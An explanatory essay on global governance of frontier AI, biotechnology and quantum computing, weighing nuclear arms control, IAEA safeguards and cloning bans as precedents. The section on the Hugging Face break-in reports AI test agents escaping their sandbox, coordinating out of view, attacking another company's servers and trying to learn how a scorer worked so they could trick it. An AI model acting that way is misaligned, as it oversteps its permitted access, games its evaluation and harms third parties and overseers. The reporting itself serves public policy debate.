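# Global governance of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, and what nuclear arms control and the human cloning bans show about it

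## What are the three technologies, and what does it mean to govern them globally?

Global technology governance is the effort to set common international rules for technologies whose effects no single country can contain. Some scientists, executives and officials want such rules for artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and quantum computing, and some of them also want development to slow down. They usually cite two precedents to show that states can do this. One is the control of nuclear weapons, which nine states hold today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s. The other is the ban on human reproductive cloning, the creation of a child with the same nuclear genes as an existing or earlier person. Dozens of countries forbid it, and no scientist has produced evidence of such a birth.

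### Frontier AI, biotechnology and quantum computing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a few developers can afford to train. Such a system is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, the network processes huge quantities of text and other data, and a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. The compute this takes is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a common rule of thumb is that it equals six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion word fragments of data would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single advanced chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about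 9,500 years to do this, while 100,000 of them would take about five weeks. The chips must constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together, in data centres that draw 100 megawatts or more. The finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and running one copy takes a small fraction of the hardware used in training.

*Governing the AI-biotech Convergence* (2026) defines biotechnology as the deliberate manipulation of organisms and biological processes to make products for medicine, farming or industry. The debate over global rules mostly concerns gene editing, DNA synthesis and research on pathogens. Gene editing changes chosen stretches of an organism's DNA. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short guide molecule to bring a cutting enzyme to a matching sequence, and the DNA changes when the cell repairs the cut. Editing an embryo, egg or sperm is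 called heritable genome editing because the change passes to later generations. DNA synthesis builds strands of DNA from a sequence on a computer. *Existential threats beyond the bomb* (Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest, 2023) reports that most suppliers voluntarily screen their customers and orders, but new benchtop machines let a laboratory print DNA without a supplier.

Pathogen research that alters viruses can go wrong without any ill intent. James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, recounts how Australian researchers trying to make a viral contraceptive instead made a mousepox virus that was lethal to every mouse. More recently, scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layered defences before the capability advances further.

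A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are physical systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, that behave according to quantum mechanics. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of both, with a number called an amplitude attached to each. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, which for 300 qubits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A measurement returns only one result, so the machine can't simply try every answer at once and report the best. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out and those of right answers reinforce each other, and researchers know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem. The large gains are in simulating molecules and materials and in factoring large numbers, and much of today's encryption depends on factoring being hard. The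 gain is more modest for searching an unsorted list, where roughly a thousand steps could replace a million. Qubits also lose their state easily, so a reliable machine needs many extra ones to correct errors. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) treats code-breaking as a future prospect, though adversaries have probably begun storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

### Why writers group the three, and where they differ

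Kavanagh (2019), in *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges*, lists all three among the technologies she expects to disrupt societies, and gives the usual reasons. Most are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Innovation happens largely outside government and often faster than officials can follow. States also increasingly regard these technologies as central to their security. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, gives an example of dual use: AI tools that speed up drug discovery could also cut the expertise, time and cost of designing a biological weapon. Both the Belfer Center and the Stanford review's contributors worry about such hazards, but they also worry about falling behind. The Belfer Center wants the United States to keep its lead in AI and biotechnology, and the Stanford review warns that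 China's larger investment in biotechnology could produce a surprise like Sputnik.

Quantum computing fits the group least well. Kavanagh names it in her opening list but leaves it out of the four fields she analyses, which are information and communications technology, AI, biotechnology and space. Its best-known risk is the exposure of secrets, whereas fears about AI and biotechnology include mass death. The three technologies also differ in ways that would affect how any rule is enforced.

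| | Frontier AI | Biotechnology | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity | In mass use and improving quickly | Gene editing and DNA synthesis are commercial; heritable editing is experimental | Mostly experimental |
| Number of actors | A few developers train the leading models; many people can run or adapt a model once its file is public | Thousands of university, company and state laboratories | A limited number of firms and research laboratories |
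| Physical footprint | Very large data centres for training, much less for use | An ordinary laboratory, sometimes a single bench | Specialised equipment, in many designs including extreme cooling |

Whether inspectors have anything to find depends on a technology's physical footprint and the number of actors involved. Seifert and his co-authors observe that nuclear weapons require vast industrial capabilities, while advances in biotechnology and AI may give small groups similar destructive power. For AI, this applies more to using a model than to training one, so rules on training would face a different problem from rules on use.

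### From Joy's "relinquishment" to Metzl's shared governance

Bill Joy, co-founder and at the time chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an influential early case for treating several new technologies as one danger. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He thought self-replication linked them, because an engineered virus or a self-copying machine multiplies, while a bomb goes off only once. He also argued that nuclear weapons had, at least for a time, required scarce materials and closely guarded information, whereas knowledge alone would be enough to create the new dangers. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, which made it hard to imagine confining them to national laboratories.

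Joy rejected defensive shields because he thought they would arrive too late or be as dangerous as the threat. That left what he called relinquishment, which included "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. In his account, the United States reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them ends up arming its enemies.

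Kurzweil (2000), the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied within months that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Hughes took the dangers as seriously as Joy did but thought relinquishment hopeless, because states would not forgo technologies that might cure diseases or supply energy. A complete ban would also stop work on the vaccines and detectors that honest parties need if others cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the 1972 convention. Hughes added that giving up research is also risky, since new technology may protect people from a natural pandemic or an asteroid. He proposed international agencies with the power to verify and enforce rules, though his own history of arms control, in which many governments refused inspectors, suggests that such power would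 be hard to obtain.

Later writers widened the list of dangers. Bess, a historian, lists AI and pandemics alongside climate change and nuclear weapons as threats that need global solutions. Jamie Metzl, a former US National Security Council official who later served on a World Health Organization committee on human genome editing, bases a programme on a similar idea. His *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance* compares regulating one technology at a time to making a new vaccine for every strain of flu. Rules on genome editing or high-risk virology are tough in some jurisdictions, weak in others and absent in the rest. Under Metzl's plan, each country would write rules in line with its own values, rather than adopt a single world code, and appoint one coordinator for global challenges. A new United Nations body would link the coordinators, run crisis exercises and grade every country's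 preparedness each year.

Metzl concedes that folding AI into the reform of world governance makes a hard task look "almost impossibly daunting". He answers that the separate problems all stem from the difficulty of collective action, so solving only one would not be enough. The body he describes would mostly advise, grade and coordinate, and he gives it no power to inspect or compel. In a more recent post, Metzl rejects both unrestricted genetic engineering and permanent prohibition, which is far from Joy's position. He also does not ask for a general slowdown, and neither he nor Joy lists quantum computing.

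### Forms of restraint

Proposals to hold a technology back differ in how much stops and for how long. A *slowdown* reduces the pace of work without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay in September 2026 that Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* describes as a call for a global slowdown. A *pause* stops work for a stated period. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A *moratorium* lasts until stated conditions are met. The technology watchdog ETC wanted one on all nanotechnology research until the safety issues had been investigated and the social effects dealt with. A *ban*, such as the one in the Biological Weapons Convention,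 has no planned end.

*Non-proliferation* keeps a capability from spreading to those who lack it, while *arms control* limits the weapons of those who already have them. Non-proliferation is the main purpose of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, an arms control agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, capped each side at 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. In AI, export controls that keep advanced chips from a rival are a kind of non-proliferation, while a limit on the size of training runs at the leading laboratories would be closer to arms control.

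*Verification* is the means by which parties check that the others comply. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Stanford review mentions a newer possibility, zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else; states might use it to confirm numbers of tactical warheads while keeping other details secret. Joy gave a useful rule here: verification gets harder as the forbidden activity comes to resemble the permitted one. A ban can also exist without any verification to speak of. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. (Hughes writes that it withdrew from the convention itself, which is a mistake.)

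International arrangements also differ in how firmly they bind. The loosest are forums and shared standards. *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control* (Kyler, 2026) mentions one such forum, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations held in Geneva in July 2026. The Codex Alimentarius sets voluntary safety guidelines for trade in food. Firmer arrangements place duties on states but leave each state to enforce them. For example, the Security Council's Resolution 1540 requires every state to adopt measures to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors. Treaties without inspections are firmer still, and treaties with inspections are the firmest. The podcast Clearer Thinking raises measures of this last kind for AI: chip tracking, thresholds for training runs, inspections and an agreement between the United States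 and China.

Slowdowns and pauses in AI have so far been voluntary steps or appeals. Moratoria range from appeals to laws, bans usually rest on national law or a treaty, and nuclear non-proliferation and arms control have relied on treaties with inspections. But each form of restraint can be more or less binding. Two governments could agree to a slowdown by treaty and send inspectors to data centres, and a ban can be little more than a declaration.

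### How an argument from precedent works

An argument from precedent uses a *source case*, in which something happened, to draw a conclusion about a *target case*, in which it has not happened yet. Its premises are that certain features of the source case produced an outcome, and that the target case has the same features and no others that would block that outcome. Its conclusion is that the outcome is possible in the target case too.

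When we compare a new technology with an earlier one, only the features that helped to produce the earlier outcome matter. Nuclear physicists and AI researchers have both warned the public about their own work, but this similarity supports a forecast of AI treaties only if the physicists' warnings helped to bring about nuclear treaties. The scarcity of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium is a more useful feature to compare, because it gives inspectors something to count.

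Joy's argument passes part of this test. Biological weapons are easy to copy once someone has made them, and so are the technologies he feared, so states have a similar reason not to be the first to make them. But the conventions he admired prohibit weapons and leave biology and chemistry legal, while he wanted to limit research with large civilian markets. Hughes's evidence against bans shows that states will not give up a whole dual-use technology, but not whether they might give up one narrow application. Reproductive cloning is relevant because many states have banned this civilian procedure while allowing related research to continue.

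People use precedents to support two claims that need different amounts of evidence. The weaker claim is that governing a powerful technology is possible because it has been done before. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) make this argument in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, writing that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. One success refutes the claim that states never restrain a powerful technology, but it doesn't show that they can restrain AI. The success also has to be real. Metzl, for instance, calls nuclear efforts "far better than nothing" and says in the same sentence that they have "significantly failed".

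The stronger claim is that new technologies should be governed by the same methods used for earlier ones. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, came close to saying this in May 2023, when he and others called for AI regulators modelled loosely on nuclear ones. This claim requires the technologies to be alike in the features those methods rely on. An agency that counts fissile material is a good model for AI only if AI has an ingredient that inspectors can count as reliably. The lesson also depends on which earlier case is chosen. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, considers nuclear weapons a counter-productive analogy and prefers the Human Genome Project, the international programme that sequenced human DNA. That example leads her to ask how to channel AI for public benefit, whereas someone who starts from nuclear weapons will look for ways to limit it.

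## Why would national rules not be enough?

A government doesn't need a treaty to regulate a laboratory on its own territory. In 2026, for example, the United States used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both for several weeks to comply, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anyone who wants international rules has to explain what measures like these leave undone. The usual explanation is an argument with five premises:

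1. The technology can cause severe harm.
2. The harm crosses borders.
3. One permissive country can undo the caution of the rest.
4. Competition keeps each country from acting alone.
5. An agreement would cost less than the harm it averts.

When a country's laboratories could cause severe harm across borders, its neighbours have a stake in what those laboratories do. That alone does not make an agreement necessary, because the neighbours might be able to protect themselves, or each country might reduce the danger on its own. This is why most of the dispute concerns the last three premises, and why the argument can succeed for one technology and fail for another.

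### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring the model to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution.

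The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet and to leave one another messages in a shared internal system. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers as honestly obtained. This corrected the common account that the agents were looking for the answers, which they already had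 a way to produce. OpenAI adds that its own version of the scorer did not check whether answers were honestly obtained, so the agents gained nothing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not find out until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

On the first premise, the incident is evidence that AI agents can take harmful actions nobody directed, and that the company running them can fail to notice for a week. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the match between a system's behaviour and its developers' intentions) as of security. But nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. There is also no evidence of malice, and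 a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Any claim that incidents like this one will lead to severe harm is therefore a forecast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's agents ran with weakened safeguards and an unusually large amount of computing time, which is reason to doubt that ordinary products would behave the same way. But OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and Amodei acknowledges milder incidents at other companies, including his own.

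The incident is weaker evidence for the second premise than it first appears, because it isn't an example of national rules being too weak to stop AI harm. It does illustrate how such harm could cross a border, since the agents chose their target for the data it held, and a company in France or Japan would have been just as exposed. But OpenAI and the target company both have their headquarters in the United States, and an American rule on isolating and monitoring models under test might have prevented the whole episode if OpenAI had obeyed it.

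Both premises hold more clearly for biotechnology, at least where infectious agents are concerned. If an accident like the one in the Australian mousepox experiment made a human virus deadlier, infected travellers could carry it to other countries. A mistake in heritable genome editing could gravely harm a child and that child's descendants, but it would not infect anyone else. A code-breaking quantum computer could expose secrets belonging to any country, but this would cause deaths only indirectly, for instance if someone used stolen credentials to attack a power grid.

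### When one careless country is enough

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low, round island on which each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the height of that wall determines how well everyone is protected. Smallpox eradication worked the same way, since the virus could return to every country as long as it circulated in one. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions is different because the total reduction matters, and each tonne avoided helps regardless of what other countries do.

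This difference determines how much a country can achieve alone. Where contributions add up, national rules help even without an agreement, although countries tend to do too little because others share the benefit. Where the weakest participant sets the outcome, any protection a country adds beyond its neighbour's level is wasted, and it would do better to help the neighbour catch up.

Risky research usually falls between the two. Suppose that ten countries each have a 1% chance per year of releasing a catastrophic virus, and that these chances are independent. The combined chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If nine of the countries cut their own risk to 0.1%, the combined chance drops to 1.9%, even though the tenth has done nothing. But if their strict rules drive risky work into the tenth country and raise its risk to 5%, the combined chance is 5.9%, and about half of the benefit is lost.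 If the tenth country is almost certain to cause a release eventually, the others can only delay the disaster.

Whether AI resembles the sea wall depends on the danger. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, is concerned with superintelligence, by which he means autonomous AI vastly more capable than humans and able to overpower a state's security forces. In his June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, he argues that even if a scientist learned to control such a system, another company or country could still rush ahead with one that nobody controls. If he is right about what the system could do, it matters little where someone builds it. His colleague Amadori concludes that states must restrict the development of powerful AI globally, not just its deployment.

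The total harm from present-day AI is closer to a sum of the harms from each laboratory, so one that monitors its agents properly removes a possible source of attacks, whatever laboratories in other countries do. The exception is a model whose developer publishes the file, because anyone can then copy it and remove the safeguards. One such release can undo the restrictions other developers place on models of the same ability.

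Biotechnology problems divide in the same way. Research on dangerous viruses resembles the example of the ten countries. Screening of DNA orders is closer to the sea wall, because a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check. But a country that bans heritable editing protects the children conceived there even if another country allows it, though some parents may travel abroad for it.

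The third premise mostly does not hold for quantum computing. A state with a code-breaking quantum computer would threaten every other state, but each of them can switch on its own to encryption that no known quantum algorithm breaks, which protects its data even if no other country does the same. Only messages that an adversary has already copied remain exposed, and an international agreement reached now could not retrieve them.

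### Three calls from 2026

Competition, the subject of the fourth premise, is the main reason AI developers have given for wanting governments to step in. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed it by the end of the month, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories believe that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

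The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they are not calling for a stop or a pause. They leave open when anyone should use the tools. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

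Amodei went further in September and asked for the slowdown itself. He wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but not to stop training them, and he proposes three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei asks governments to require it of the other companies.
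2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for the companies to arrange among themselves.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

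Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. With today's models, he argues, "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want China to use that time to overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

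Miotti asks governments to prohibit superintelligence. The United States would ban its development at home and then seek an international agreement under which each member kept its own territory free of it. If a non-member tried to build it, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti repeated the call in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. He builds on a 2025 statement that, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, had over 50,000 signatories. That statement would allow the prohibition to end once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which makes it a moratorium. Miotti's essay sets no such conditions, so his proposal is closer to a ban, though it would leave existing AI systems legal.

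### How far can one country slow down alone?

Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, stating the fourth premise in its strongest form: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That may be true of stopping, but companies have slowed down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI delayed training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic let evaluators in before any law required it to. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed the July statement, wants laboratories to begin designing ways to pace development before the government gets involved.

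*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines principles for US legislation, including a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before developers may use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day period, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would delay it by two or three days. These are medians of very wide distributions, but even if they are several times too low, the measures would delay full automation only by months.

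Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume work as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei hopes for a year or two and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". US law and export controls might provide most of the time needed if it is about as long as the American lead, but not if it is ten years. Nobody knows how long the alignment problem will take to solve, so this disagreement is hard to settle with evidence.

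The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. He also notes that Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would get there first is an objection to a unilateral pause, and wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. The answer would show how much Amodei's argument depends on the fourth premise. If he would still refuse, he must have a reason other than competition, such as the value of AI's benefits.

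Competition between countries does less to discourage national rules in some parts of biotechnology. Countries that banned reproductive cloning did so without waiting for others, and they gave up little military or commercial advantage. Competition matters more for biological weapons, which the Soviet Union continued to develop in secret after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In quantum computing, no major power is likely to give up code-breaking alone, but countries that can change their own encryption can protect themselves even if none does.

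### What would an agreement cost?

The fifth premise is that an agreement is worth having when Δ*p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Here Δ*p* is how much the agreement lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do, and *C* is the combined burden of delayed benefits, enforcement and new dangers from the agreement.

Delaying AI can lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If, for illustration, advanced AI would prevent 5% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would result in three million deaths. Even counting only people now alive, that delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about one in 2,700. The comparison therefore depends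 largely on how likely extinction is. People who think it is a real possibility can accept many deaths from delay in return for a small reduction in the risk, while those who dismiss it see no benefit to weigh against those deaths. A slowdown could also increase the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

A critic of Miotti takes the second view in a reply in Persuasion. He thinks AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, because the systems that could design a deadly virus could also design a universal vaccine. A ban on developing them, he argues, would prevent both. He rejects the assumptions that intelligence can be measured on one scale, that machines can improve themselves without limit, and that they will form their own goals.

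The critic is right to object to the idea of limitless improvement, but the advocates' case doesn't depend on that idea. Progress could level off eventually and still pass the point at which people lose control. The Hugging Face incident counts partly against his view of independent goals. Agents there went far outside their assignment and adopted aims from one another, although everything they did came from trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests they were hostile to people. He also argues that AI has become more transparent, since anyone can read a chatbot's written reasoning. But OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning, and its monitoring still missed the attack. The critic does support regulation. He wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, and an international statement that designing deadly viruses is unacceptable.

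Adam Thierer makes the broader case against global control in the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He considers a worldwide regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He argues that measures against one existential risk can create another, including war, and that no major power will give up capabilities its adversaries are pursuing, openly or in secret. Thierer accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against particular malicious uses, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons. Otherwise he prefers constant communication between governments and developers, professional norms and informal rules, while the United States keeps pace with its adversaries.

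Events in the autumn of 2026 gave Thierer some support. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay by Alberto, reports that President Trump answered Amodei's call with "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the call as an attempt to hold China back. Yet the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline sets no limits on AI, but it is the kind of communication that Thierer recommends and that any later agreement would need.

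His warning about lost benefits applies more strongly to the other two technologies. Hughes's point about vaccines counts against any general halt to biotechnology, so only narrow restrictions have much chance of satisfying the fifth premise. Limits on quantum computing would sacrifice advances in chemistry and materials to prevent a harm that new encryption can mostly prevent with less sacrifice.

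On AI, Miotti argues that states have a selfish reason to comply, since no government gains from a system that could overpower its own security forces. He adds that they could check on one another, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and data centres are visible by satellite. Sceptics once dismissed nuclear non-proliferation too, he says, and no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But fear of retaliation may explain why states haven't used their nuclear weapons, and his treaty would have to stop states from building the AI systems at all. Miotti also concedes that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He treats this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a problem for his proposal, because a permanent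 ban would have to hold even after states lost the means to enforce it.

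## How was nuclear arms control built, and how well has it worked?

### The plan for international ownership

Seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, five consultants to the US State Department proposed a way to control nuclear energy worldwide. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out the plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (text at Atomic Archive). They rejected the simplest solution, a treaty outlawing the bomb, because they thought it inadequate even with international inspectors. Plants that make reactor fuel use much the same materials and equipment as plants that make bomb material, so inspectors would constantly have to guess at a government's intentions.

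The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to do the dangerous work itself. In their chapter on raw materials, reproduced by Atomic Archive, they proposed that it own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits. It would also run the enrichment plants and the reactors that produce plutonium, and leave safer activities, such as research and medicine, to individual countries. Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If no country could lawfully mine uranium, inspectors could treat any national mine as a violation without having to establish what the ore was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government could gain a great lead over the others by seizing those on its territory.

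Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as US representative, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the talks deadlocked because the Americans wanted an agreement on controls before any reductions, while the Soviets wanted a ban before any serious negotiation.

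Ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals at the end of December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan died because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Documents from Stalin's files, analysed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, make it doubtful that a compromise on the veto would have saved the plan, although a press report at the time, in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called the veto over punishments the only major point of difference. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. He did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose all verification. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own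 bomb.

According to OSTI's *international control*, American officials, for their part, refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls. They saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and were rapidly sending their own soldiers home. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would spread civilian nuclear technology and discourage its military use. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes that he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and draw public attention away from the weapons. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. It owned no mines or plants, and its main task was to help countries use nuclear energy and to check some of what they did with it. Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the tools they could agree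 on rather than the most foolproof ones.

Serious limits on weapons came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. In 1963 the two countries and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy warned the same year that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Both superpowers wanted to prevent that, and together they drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

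The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts the International Atomic Energy Agency's accounting rules and inspections, known as safeguards. In return, these members keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for this, and any member may withdraw with three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

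### How safeguards work

The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because acquiring weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Both elements are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

A country first declares all its nuclear material and the layout of every facility that holds it. Each facility keeps accounts like those of a warehouse. The operator takes the amount present at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a physical stocktake. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg. If the stocktake finds 109 kg, inspectors must decide whether the missing kilogram is due to theft, material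 stuck in pipes or a measurement error.

The IAEA compares such gaps with a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material needed to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It also sets itself a deadline for detecting a diversion, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
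| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These thresholds are open to dispute. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with less. Accounting also works badly at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

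Seals and cameras compensate for some of this. Inspectors put numbered seals on containers that should stay closed, and later check them for tampering. Cameras photograph storage halls and fuel ponds often enough that no one could move a heavy container out of view between pictures. Inspectors also visit regularly to count fuel assemblies, weigh material, measure its radiation and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. A laboratory can tell from a few specks of dust on a cloth whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

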